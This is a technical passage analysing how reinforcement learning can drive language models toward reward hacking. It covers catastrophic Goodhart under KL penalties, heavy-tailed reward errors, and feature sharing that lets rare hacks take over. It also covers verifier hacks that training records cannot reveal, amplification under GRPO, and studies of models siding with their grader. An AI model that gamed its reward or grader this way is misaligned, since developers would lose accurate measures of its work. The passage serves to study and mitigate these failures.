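which means that the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while personal wealth is a familiar example of a heavy one.

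Suppose the learned reward is heavy-tailed and averages 0 under the starting policy. Pick a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$. Now build a new policy that raises the total probability of outputs scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, keeps their proportions to one another, and scales everything else down slightly to make room. Each of the favoured outputs scores more than $t$, so together they add at least about $(c/t) \times t = c$ to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

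$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)} \;\le\; \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

For a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$. For any fixed $c$, however large, the penalty therefore shrinks to zero as $t$ rises, while the gain stays at $c$ or more.

Suppose the chance of a score above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for large $x$, and the aim is to raise the average score by 10. With a threshold $t$ of 10,000, the new policy uses the extreme outputs once in a thousand samples, and the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). With $t$ at a million, it uses them once in 100,000 samples, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the tail is exponential instead, so that the chance of a score above $x$ is $e^{-x}$, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold. Higher scores are then so much rarer that raising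 the threshold doesn't meaningfully reduce the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if a quantity is light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits its average, and that the average returns to its starting value as the divergence goes to zero.

These statements about distributions of numbers also apply to language models, because generating text only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues can therefore multiply each output's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then derive the token-by-token policy that produces the new distribution.

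If the learned reward is heavy-tailed and utility is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward, an arbitrarily small KL divergence, and an average utility no better than the starting policy's. This is called catastrophic Goodhart. No fixed $\beta$ prevents it. The sum in the tilt's denominator is infinite for every $\beta$, so no best penalised policy exists.

The policies in the construction behave almost exactly like the starting policy and keep nearly all its variety, but they rarely produce a wildly overrated output. Collapsing onto Bad, by contrast, destroys both quality and variety. Training hasn't improved the outputs here, but on average it has done little harm. That result depends on utility having light tails in both directions. If an overrated output could be bad enough, producing one in every 100,000 outputs might still be a disaster.

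An optimiser also might not choose these policies. A model with a limited output length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards can't be truly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call them effectively heavy-tailed if they take large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well. But with finitely many outputs the tilt formula applies again, and it favours any output whose score divided by $\beta$ exceeds the logarithm of its rarity by enough. The most extreme outputs in an effectively heavy tail easily meet this condition, so the exact optimum again collapses, putting almost all its probability on them. Kwa and colleagues describe their near-start policies as one family of high-scoring policies, not a unique optimum, and expect both the reward and the divergence to grow without limit in most cases.

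Policies near the starting one have a better chance of being the best policy under a limit on the divergence than under a fixed $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target. With a limit of 0.5 nats, a policy can put at most about 2% of its probability on an output that started at one in a trillion. If that output's score is enormous, the policy scores higher by using all the allowed divergence to make that output more likely than by using any of it to improve ordinary answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that, in general, a KL penalty bounds how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The probability of a hack is sure to stay small only if both the divergence and the hack's starting probability are small.

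### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the best policy's average utility grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero.

The factor $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ in the tilt formula splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$. If the error $X$ is independent of utility $V$, the second factor has the same average at every level of utility, so it cancels. Provided the averages are finite, the best policy's utility is then exactly what it would be if the reward had no error, although the errors still inflate the learned reward.

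The three-output example breaks this assumption, because the one large positive error belongs to the worst output. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice too, and warn that obvious ways to weaken it make the theorem false. In their counterexample, utility follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with utility between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with variance 4, and all other outputs have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. Yet if an optimiser keeps only outputs above an ever higher learned reward, almost all of them turn out to be ordinary outputs with lucky errors. (The paper gives the limiting utility as 0. It works out at 1, the top of the noisy range, but either way utility stops improving.)

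Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also conditioned on a high learned reward, but studied two cases where the goal and the error are statistically dependent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal rises without limit, whatever their correlation. In the heavy-tailed case, they drew the errors so that large ones tend to accompany poor outputs. The goal then fell to its minimum as selection grew stricter, which is worse than catastrophic Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had distinguished optimisation that is merely useless for the true goal from optimisation that harms it. Whether a heavy-tailed error makes optimisation useless or harmful seems to depend on what the extreme outputs are like.

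### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with heavier tails than a normal distribution and one outlier. The Llama texts are the more relevant test, because a chat model is a more realistic starting policy than a random token generator.

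Sampling gives little evidence about outputs too rare to appear in the sample, so they also used a search method, originally designed for attacking chat models, to look for inputs that maximized Starling's score. The search found higher scores, but on text that Llama would almost never write. A policy that used the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same divergence, a policy could instead always choose from the highest-scoring 600,000th of Llama's own distribution.

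This is decent evidence that the two models did not have catastrophically heavy-tailed rewards. It is weaker evidence about the models' errors, because the team measured the learned reward and not its difference from utility. The error could in principle be heavy-tailed even when the reward is light-tailed, if utility cancels it out, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. Their search also covered only a tiny part of a space of more than $10^{2000}$ sequences. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to create heavy tails artificially for their main experiments.

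However, light tails do not rule out a rare bad output. Bad's learned reward is only 1.0, and a bounded reward has the lightest possible tail. Kwa and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments, utility fell under heavy optimisation of small reward models, which light-tailed, independent errors would not explain. They suspect that the errors depend on utility, which is also the problem with Bad.

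Heavy-tailed rewards may become more common as the source of reward changes. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post presenting the same theorems, gives several examples. An agent that exploits a bug in a physics simulator can get values thousands of times larger than normal. A model that rates outputs on an unlimited scale might be tricked into giving an enormous rating. An agent rewarded with money has a heavy-tailed reward because wealth is heavy-tailed.

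Kwa and colleagues ran one training experiment with an artificial heavy tail. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with PPO and a KL target, using a reward model as the true utility and adding an error term that depended on how often "the" appeared. Midway through, the text was still readable but used "the" more than usual. By the end it was mostly "the" repeated, and the learned reward had passed a billion. The final policy was far below its starting quality, so this looks more like collapse than like the near-start policies of the theorem. Training could also reach the hack gradually from outputs the model was already sampling, because almost every English text contains "the" and each extra one raised the reward.

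### Capping how much likelier an output can become

The forum post suggests two remedies. One is to keep the reward within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. This removes heavy tails, but the rewards in the three-output example are already in such a range, and the best policy still favors Bad when $\beta$ is small. Bounding the reward can also introduce a new error when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which should account for huge losses.

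The other remedy is to cap how far any output's odds can rise above their starting level. For rare outputs, this is almost the same as capping the ratio of new to old probability, which is easier to work with. If that ratio is capped at $C$, the best policy raises the highest-scoring output to $C$ times its starting probability, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. With $C = 2$, Bad gets 0.2% and Good gets 99.8%. The ground-truth reward is then 0.998, higher than any KL penalty achieves in the example. Bad gets 10% with $C = 100$, and the policy always returns Bad once $C$ reaches 1,000.

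The post likens this to quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of the starting policy's outputs, as ranked by the learned reward. If it picks from the top half, no output can become more than twice as likely. With a cap of $C$, the total probability of bad outputs can rise by at most a factor of $C$, even if an adversary chose the errors in the learned reward. Unlike the KL penalty, a cap limits each output's final probability in proportion to its starting probability, so if an output is a billion times rarer at the start, its limit is a billion times lower.

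A cap on how many times more likely training can make an output limits rare good outputs as much as rare bad ones. If a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, a cap of 100 keeps its success rate from exceeding 1%, however reliable the reward is. The cap must also apply to whole outputs rather than to individual tokens, because doubling the probability of each token in a 24-token text would make the text nearly 17 million times as likely.

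Zhang and colleagues study a middle ground between the two, the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, so limiting it is equivalent to the cap. They prove that for every order above 1, a fixed limit on the divergence also limits the gain in learned reward for a broad class of heavy tails. At order 2, the best policy multiplies an output's starting probability by how much its reward exceeds some threshold, whereas under the KL penalty it multiplies by an exponential of the reward. If the threshold is 0.5 in the three-output example, Bad gets a probability of only 0.3%.

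Order 2 is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large ratios much more than KL does. The chi-squared divergence from the starting policy is 1 for always Good and 999 for always Bad, while the KL divergence for always Bad is only about ten times that for always Good. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the chi-squared divergence in a lower bound on the true improvement, for learned rewards with a known correlation to the ground truth. A higher learned reward raises the bound and a larger chi-squared divergence lowers it, so a policy can't get a good guarantee by concentrating on a single rare output.

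Readers of the forum post objected more to the threat than to the remedy. One asked how a model could learn such a policy without producing the extreme outputs during training. Outputs that score highly enough to change the policy despite being so rare should stand out as outliers, the reader argued, and developers could catch them. The post had said that it could be impossible to tell a hacking policy from the starting policy by its behaviour. The reply conceded the point and changed "impossible" to "difficult". It also said that the main worry was future training methods, which might optimise better and be harder to inspect.

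Another reader expected utility to be about as heavy-tailed as error, in which case almost nothing follows from the theorems. According to the reply, a KL limit does then allow any combination of outcomes, including infinite utility, and the independence assumption needed to say more is "pretty unrealistic". A third reader brought up penalties on the situations an agent reaches instead of on its actions. These penalties address a separate problem, and the same construction applies if they measure distance with KL.

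### Time

The first objection applies to all the end-point results, because they don't show whether training would reach the policy they describe. In the numerical example with a threshold of a million, the favoured outputs had a combined starting probability of $10^{-18}$. The policy that exploits them exists and is very close to the starting policy, but a run that learned only from its own samples would need about a billion billion samples to produce one of these outputs.

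The same gap appears in the three-output example. If Bad starts at one in a trillion and $\beta$ is 0.005, the best penalised policy returns Bad more than 99.999% of the time. But with batches of 512 samples, a run that stayed near its starting policy would take about two billion batches, on average, to sample Bad once. The reward advantage Bad needs to dominate the best policy grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while the expected number of samples needed to find it grows in direct proportion. The tilt formula has no term for the number of updates, so it gives the same answer however long the run is.

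## The path of training when outputs share parameters

When every output has its own logit, the push on Bad's logit is Bad's probability times its advantage, which is tiny when that probability is one in a thousand. In a neural network, outputs share parameters, so an update that reinforces one answer also changes the probability of every answer the network represents in a similar way, including answers the run has never sampled.

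### How reinforcing Good moves Bad

Shang and colleagues work out the effect for their linear softmax policy, whose logits are inner products of the shared parameters $\theta$ with each output's features $\phi(y)$. The gradient of the average reward is the sum, over all outputs, of probability times advantage times features. Taking its inner product with $\phi(y)$ gives the speed of $y$'s logit under gradient flow:

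$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle \phi(y), \theta\rangle = \pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z \neq y} \pi(z)A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle$$

The first part is $y$'s own term, and the sum contains a cross term for each other output $z$. A cross term depends on how common $z$ is, not on how common $y$ is. If no two outputs share features, the inner products are zero and only $y$'s own term remains.

At the start of the example, with feature vectors of length 1, Bad's own term is 0.001 × 0.35, about 0.00035, and Good's is 0.5 × 0.15, about 0.075. Suppose Bad's features have an inner product of 0.5 with Good's and 0 with Middling's. Good then adds about 0.037 to the rate at which Bad's logit rises, roughly 100 times as much as Bad's own term. Since the run samples Good often, Bad's logit rises even if no batch ever contains Bad.

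The early rise in Bad's logit has almost nothing to do with the learned reward's error on Bad. Correcting that score from 1.0 to 0 makes Bad's own term negative, but the speed of its logit only falls from 0.0377 to 0.0370. With the ground-truth reward for all three outputs, Bad's logit would rise faster, at about 0.062, because Good has a larger advantage under that reward. So the early rise is a fault of generalisation. This fits a theorem by Shang and colleagues that, for a limited time, an error confined to improbable enough outputs barely changes the path of training.

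Shang and colleagues also describe when cross terms can lift a low-reward output. The average reward never falls under gradient flow, so an output that scores below the initial average has a negative own term throughout training. It can gain only if outputs that score above the average have similar features. Shang and colleagues treat this as a misalignment between the features and the reward, and expect it not to arise when similar outputs deserve similar scores. A confident correct answer and a confident false one could break that pattern if the features reflect confidence more than truth.

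### When similarity speeds up a takeover

A rising logit does not by itself let Bad overtake Good, because Good's logit is rising too. If the feature vectors have length 1, Middling has nothing in common with the other two, and $\rho$ is the inner product between Good and Bad, subtracting one logit equation from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(\text{Bad})}{\pi(\text{Good})} = (1-\rho)\,\big[\pi(\text{Bad})A(\text{Bad}) - \pi(\text{Good})A(\text{Good})\big]$$

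With separate logits, $\rho$ is 0 and the rate is just the bracket, which is negative as long as Good's push is larger, so Bad becomes less likely relative to Good. Similarity multiplies that rate by $1-\rho$, so Bad still loses ground, but more slowly. With $\rho = 0.5$, Bad's probability rises from 0.1% to about 0.114% as Good replaces Middling, then falls.

The slower fall matters later, when Middling has nearly vanished. The average learned reward then approaches 0.8, Good's advantage falls below zero, and Bad begins to gain probability. How long the takeover lasts depends on how much of Bad is left by then. The table follows the equations until Bad overtakes Good, with exact gradients and no KL penalty. Time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size.

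| Bad's features | Lowest odds of Bad against Good | Time until Bad overtakes Good |
|---|---|---|
| Twice Good's features | 1 in 500 (the starting odds) | A few hundred |
| Inner product 0.5 with Good's | 1 in 2,500 | 21,000 |
| Nothing in common with Good's | 1 in 56,000 | 310,000 |
| Inner product −0.5 with Good's | 1 in 270 million | 1.3 billion |
| −2 times Good's features | Falls toward zero | Never |

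The error in the reward is the same in every row, but a moderate resemblance to Good makes the takeover happen about 15 times sooner, and a moderate opposition to Good makes it take about 4,000 times longer.

In the first row, Bad is a more extreme version of Good, such as a gushing answer rather than a warm one. Each update that reinforces Good raises Bad's logit twice as much as Good's, so Bad gains from the start. Even if the learned reward gave Bad its correct score of 0 and left the other scores unchanged, Bad's odds against Good would climb about fivefold, to nearly 1 in 100, before its own negative term pulled them down. Generalisation can therefore make Bad common enough for the run to sample it regularly even without an error in Bad's reward, but whether it stays that common depends on its score.

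The last row shows the opposite extreme, where training never reaches Bad, the output with the highest learned reward. Reinforcing Good pushes Bad's logit down twice as fast as it pushes Good's up, and Bad's probability falls faster than Middling's. By the time Good's advantage has shrunk, Bad is too rare to reverse the trend, and the policy settles on Good with a learned reward of 0.8. The same features allow a policy that always returns Bad and earns 1.0, but reaching it would require moving the parameters in the opposite direction, which lowers the learned reward at first. For the same reason, training on a perfect reward can fail to find the best answer if its features are opposed to those of a common, decent answer.

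These figures depend on the features staying fixed. A real network's features change during training, so two answers that have little in common at the start may have more in common later, and nobody can directly measure $\rho$ for an output the model has never produced.

### Hacks that pass the same check as correct answers

In the three-output example, Bad scores higher than Good. With a pass-or-fail check, an accepted wrong answer only ties with a correct one, so the reward does not directly favor either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Moya, Thornley and Lin, examines this case with a verifier that never rejects a correct response. Unlike this verifier, a reward learned from comparisons gives graded scores and can err in both directions, but the verifier setup allows an exact account of how shared parameters move probability between right and wrong answers.

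Write $p$ for the probability that the verifier accepts a response and $q$ for the hacked share. The probability of a correct response is then $p(1-q)$. Under gradient flow $p$ never falls, but the reward depends only on $p$ and puts no constraint on $q$. Differentiating $p(1-q)$ shows that correctness falls exactly when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot marks the rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift toward hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more of them. Moya and colleagues prove that a run contains two times between which reward rises and correctness falls if and only if this inequality holds at some moment.

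The hacked share can therefore grow even as the model gives more correct responses. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 20% of those are hacked, so 48% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 70% and the hacked share to 25%, correct responses rise to 52.5%. At 70% acceptance, the hacked share would have to exceed about 31% for the model to be correct less often than at the start.

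What makes the hacked share grow? For each of the three groups, correct responses $G$, hacks $H$ and rejected responses $N$, let $\bar s$ be the gradient of the log of that group's total probability. This vector is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely. The gradient of the reward points from the rejected group toward the accepted ones, and since a fraction $q$ of accepted responses are hacks, it equals

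$$p(1-p)\,\big[(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\big]$$

The log odds of a hack against a correct response, $z = \log(q/(1-q))$, change at the rate given by the inner product of this gradient with $\bar s_H - \bar s_G$:

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\,\Big[\underbrace{(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\|\bar s_H - \bar s_G\|^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

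Hack bias comes from the hacks the policy already produces. It is never negative and increases with the share of responses that are hacks, so an increase in hacking can cause further increases. Correctness-to-hack leakage comes from the correct responses. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones.

Leakage largely determines whether a rare hack grows, because hack bias shrinks in proportion to $q$ and leakage does not. If each group has one output and the outputs have separate logits, leakage is −1 and hack bias is $2q$. The hacked share then grows only if it already exceeds one half, and it shrinks if the hack starts out rarer than the correct answer.

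Shared features can reverse this. Suppose all the output vectors have length 1, and the correct output has an inner product of 0.7 with the rejected output and 0.5 with the hack, while the hack and the rejected output have an inner product of 0. Leakage is then +0.2. When the verifier accepts half of all responses, the odds of the hack against the correct answer grow by about 5% per unit of time, whether the hack starts at one in a thousand or one in a trillion. This happens because the correct output resembles the rejected one, so training that pushes the rejected output down also pushes down the correct output, but not the hack. A correct program and a buggy attempt at the same algorithm might be related in this way, with the hack being a program that stores the answers to the tests.

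Moya and colleagues also trained policies in contextual bandits, which are bandit problems with more than one prompt, and reward hacking emerged. The hacked share can start growing and then stop, because the growth condition is local and can hold at one time and fail at another.

### What the training record leaves out

A developer could not detect the hacks just by keeping better logs. Moya and colleagues imagine a complete record of a run, containing every prompt, sampled response, verifier verdict, parameter and gradient. They compare a world where all accepted responses are correct with one where some are hacks. Training uses only the verdicts, not whether the responses are actually correct, so both worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities. Any alarm computed from the record alone therefore goes off equally often in both.

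Even when we know that hacks exist, any accepted response is correct under one set of labels consistent with the verifier and a hack under another. A method that guesses from the record will be wrong about that response at least half the time under one of the two sets.

Someone might add a correction to each update to make hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. The third result is that a correction that uses only the record can't do this under every consistent set of labels. Some other set swaps the hacks and the correct responses, so an update that suppresses hacks under the first set suppresses correct responses under the second. The result also applies to a KL penalty, since it depends only on the policy and its starting point.

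These theorems rule out guarantees when any labelling consistent with the verdicts is allowed, however implausible. They don't apply to a programmer who reads an accepted program and sees that it prints stored answers, because the programmer also knows what the program was for. In the terms of the theorems, that knowledge is additional feedback about correctness.

A reward model trained on human comparisons is better grounded, because the comparisons contain information about quality. But once developers freeze the reward model, a long reinforcement learning run can produce millions of scored outputs without adding any evidence about whether Bad deserves its score of 1.0.

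Moya and colleagues get further evidence from audits. Each audit shows whether one accepted response is truly correct, which rules out every set of labels that disagrees. They use the results to add a term, called projected audit correction, to the update. Shared parameters make this term hard to design, because lowering the probability of a hack also lowers that of any correct response with similar features. Some direction lowers the probability of hacks and raises that of correct responses, unless the gradients of the two probabilities point exactly the same way or one of them is zero. The verdicts alone aren't enough to find that direction.

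They prove that their correction has both effects at the current policy if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push toward hacks. In the bandits, it reduced hacks and increased correctness even though they audited only some of the responses.

Rarity also makes hacks hard to find by auditing. If one accepted response in a thousand is a hack, 300 random audits have only a 26% chance of finding any. Shared features partly make up for this, because training on a correction to one hack also lowers the probability of similar hacks. Auditors therefore don't need to find every one.

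### Hacks that recur across prompts

Each calculation so far uses a single prompt or, as in the verifier analysis, treats all prompts together. With many prompts, a hack that is rare on each one can still receive a large total push from training if it is the same trick on every prompt.

Take $N$ copies of the three-output example, one per prompt, and train on their average reward. Suppose each Good answer is specific to its prompt and has nothing in common with the others, while any two Bad answers have features with an inner product of 0.5. Each Good logit moves only when its own prompt comes up, so its speed is $0.075/N$. Each Bad logit also gains from every other Bad answer, so its speed is

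$$\frac{0.00035}{N}\,\big[1 + 0.5\,(N-1)\big]$$

With about 430 prompts, the logits of Good and Bad rise at the same speed. With 10,000 prompts, Bad's logit rises about 23 times as fast as Good's from the start, even though Bad's probability on each prompt is only one in a thousand. For a hack that starts at a probability of one in a million, the speeds are equal at about 430,000 prompts.

Correct answers usually have something in common too, and even a small overlap between them would undo this result. If the Good answers had an inner product of 0.0024 with one another, Good's logit would stay ahead of Bad's at the start for any number of prompts, because Good is so much more common. The hack gains an advantage over answers that the model must learn one prompt at a time, but not easily over a general skill that the model already uses half the time.

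*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar calculation to real training, but to behaviours rather than single outputs. Each behaviour can appear in many different responses. The training used GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt and rescales their advantages. Under the report's approximation, each batch changes a behaviour's log-weight by an amount proportional to the fraction of responses that show it times its average advantage. The report found that this product predicted changes during reinforcement learning better than the behaviour's starting frequency alone. It also compared predicted with realised gains in reward across 318 runs.

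The rule groups all responses that share a behaviour, so it can work without a separate count for each one. It is less reliable when the behaviour is rare, because a developer who sees no examples in the starting policy's samples would estimate its frequency as zero and predict no growth.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more formal version called Trait Selection Decomposition. This framework divides the change in how often a model shows a trait into distinct, measurable training pressures. Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They aim to find which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can act on the cause.

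The forum post *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training helps a general strategy, in this case reward-seeking, become dominant even if it starts out rare. The toy model divides a language model's attempts at each task into those that reason about how to obtain reward and those that do not. Each kind of attempt has its own skill level, which rises faster the more often the language model makes that kind of attempt. Learning in one environment also transfers to others, and more strongly between similar environments. Both kinds of attempt can eventually earn full reward, so the outcome depends on which one gets ahead early.

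In this model, more varied training can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. When both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the runs that reward-seeking wins and the runs it loses is roughly a straight line. The calculation with $N$ prompts also gives a straight line, because the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to Bad's starting probability. The pattern held in the post's simulations of environments that differed in difficulty and similarity, but only under the assumptions that reward-seeking gave better results on average at the start and transferred between environments at least as well as ordinary skills did.

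The author calls several other assumptions strong and unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help the reward-seeking attempts at all. A reader added that arithmetic probably generalises well too, without being a form of reward-seeking. If so, varied training should favour whatever is general, including honest competence, so a rare bad output such as a hack benefits only if it is more general or more profitable than the good behaviour it competes with.

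Evidence that reinforcement learning has this effect on language models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for it by using synthetic documents to teach a model that its grader wanted one thing and that users or other authorities wanted another. They did this with versions of the model from different stages of a training run and reported that later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on the open model Olmo 3, using checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such shift. Such comparisons test whether reward-seeking rose, but not whether variety caused any rise. To test that, someone would have to train the same starting model on narrower and broader sets of tasks with the same compute, and measure how often each resulting model uses the hack.

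## Simulations with sampled updates

Unlike gradient flow, a real run learns only from the outputs it samples. If Bad has its own logit and does not appear in a group of samples, that logit does not change, and Bad's probability changes only because the other logits do.

### The chance of never drawing Bad

If Bad's probability stays at 0.001, the chance that $n$ samples all miss it is $0.999^n$, which is 37% after 1,000 samples and 5% after 3,000. The exact gradient describes the average over many such runs, but no single run behaves like the average. More than a third of runs get no information about Bad from their first 1,000 samples, and the rest get it in one or more sudden jumps.

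Bad's probability also changes during training. The chance of missing it throughout is then roughly

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_t \pi_t(\text{Bad})\Big)$$

where the sum runs over all samples drawn. With separate logits and exact gradients, the odds of Bad against Good fall to 1 in 56,000 before they recover. At that level, another 1,000 samples miss Bad 98% of the time, so a run that has missed Bad early will probably go on missing it for a long while.

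A run that answers each prompt 16 times has only a 1.6% chance of drawing a given prompt's Bad, but over 10,000 prompts it draws Bad on about 160. How much the policy learns from those 160 groups of 16 answers depends on how the training method scales the advantages.

### What one draw does

GRPO draws a group of outputs for one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 outputs tie and one scores higher by $\delta$. The high scorer is $15\delta/16$ above the mean, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}\,\delta/16$, so its advantage is

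$$\frac{15\,\delta/16}{\sqrt{15}\,\delta/16} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$$

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the edge $\delta$, so Bad gets the same advantage whether it beats Good by 0.2 or by 0.002. Without the division, its advantage would be 0.19 in the first case and 0.0019 in the second. The details of the formula barely matter. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training with groups of 16, where the mean of the other 15 rewards is subtracted from each reward and the difference is divided by a slightly different estimate of the standard deviation. A lone high scorer then gets an advantage of exactly 4.

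The cancellation happens only when the other outputs' rewards tie. At the start of the three-output example, a typical group that contains Bad also has about eight Goods and seven Middlings. The spread in their rewards increases the standard deviation, and Bad's advantage is 1.9. Once Good has replaced Middling, the other 15 outputs are nearly always all Good, so their rewards tie. With exact gradients, Bad would grow very slowly at this stage, because its probability is tiny and its edge is only 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the small edge from slowing Bad's growth, though the tiny probability still does.

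The division makes Bad overtake Good much sooner. With separate logits and no division, the takeover happens at a time of about 310,000. With the division, groups of 16 and small steps, the average dynamics give about 11,000. Part of the speedup comes from larger steps, since the division multiplies the push on Good by about 6.5 at the start. If a developer lowered the step size to compensate, the takeover would still happen more than four times sooner.

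With large steps, a single draw of Bad can be enough to start a drift toward it. Suppose the policy returns Bad once in a thousand samples and Good otherwise, and the step size is 10. One group containing Bad multiplies the odds of Bad against Good by about 127, which raises the probability of Bad to 11%. The next group then has an 85% chance of containing Bad again. Without the division, the same draw would multiply the odds by only 1.26.

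For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update exactly. If $k$ of $G$ outputs pass, it equals

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of log probability for the outputs that passed and failed. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma$ is at most one half, the division always enlarges the update, and it does so most when nearly all the outputs agree.

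*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same effect in a two-class model of GRPO. When the reward is accurate, the speed of change is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, where $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer. With ordinary policy gradient, the exponent would be 2. An output that the reward favours and that starts at one in a million therefore becomes common in a time proportional to 2,000 under GRPO, compared with 1,000,000 under ordinary policy gradient. This speedup assumes very large groups. With groups of 16, the speed is only about 12% of the prediction when the output's probability is one in a thousand, because most groups don't contain it.

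Groups in which all outputs receive the same reward produce no update, and some developers replace them. The Indic-first model's training, for example, discards these groups and samples again. If all common outputs tied and Bad scored higher, this method would discard 98.4% of groups, and every remaining group would contain Bad. Bad would then appear in every update instead of one in 63, although the policy would have to generate many more outputs per update.

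The same arithmetic helps rare good answers. *Beyond Variance* (2026) calls this effect rare-event amplification and uses it to train on fewer prompts. Its derivation gives wrong answers an adjustable penalty. The penalty scales the standard deviation and each reward's difference from the mean by the same factor, so it cancels out of the advantage.

An experiment with language agents shows how damaging it can be to lose information about the size of rewards. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded agents in a text-based household game with 10 for completing a task, plus a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the variation in reward came from the bonus, and the division scaled it up to full size. Wang tried three coefficients for the bonus, from 0.01 to 0.1, and the agents ended with a success rate of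 0% or 1% each time. Removing only the division restored normal performance. The experiment confirms that a tiny reward can dominate, but it does not test a rare output, because these agents earned the bonus all the time.

With a learned reward, exact ties between different answers are unlikely. If the scores of ordinary good answers vary by 0.1 and Bad beats them by 0.002, Bad's edge is negligible compared with that variation. The √15 effect should therefore be strongest under pass-or-fail checks, or after a policy has collapsed so far that its samples are nearly identical.

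### A faithful solution against a hack

Geodesic compared exact and sampled updates in simulations with three possible outputs. A faithful solution gets a reward of 0.8 because the model can honestly solve 80% of the tasks, a hack gets 1.0 because it always works, and a failure gets 0. The simulations use RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other samples in the group from each sample's reward. Bay and Yearick show that this is equivalent to subtracting the group mean, up to a constant factor that the step size can absorb. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't produce the amplification just described.

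With exact gradients, the outcome after a fixed number of steps depended on the starting probabilities. The policy moved to the hack when both solutions started out equally likely, but learned the faithful solution first when the hack started out less likely. For example, if 90% of attempts fail at the start, 8% are faithful and 2% are hacks, the average reward is 0.084. The gradient on the faithful logit is then 0.08 × 0.716, or about 0.057, compared with 0.02 × 0.916, or about 0.018, for the hack. The hack's higher reward makes little difference at this stage because both solutions are far better than failing.

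That protection is temporary. As with Good and Bad, the hack starts to gain on the faithful solution once the average reward nears 0.8. Geodesic notes that the exact path always reaches the hack eventually, so a start is "safe" only for a given number of steps.

Geodesic also ran many sampled simulations from each of four starting policies, using whichever of its two settings had smaller groups and larger steps. From some starts, the runs ended spread widely between the faithful solution and the hack. Even from starts whose exact path ended at the faithful solution, some runs learned the hack instead because they sampled it early, which made them more likely to sample it again. In a companion simulation with two equally rewarded outputs, larger groups and smaller steps kept the runs closer together.

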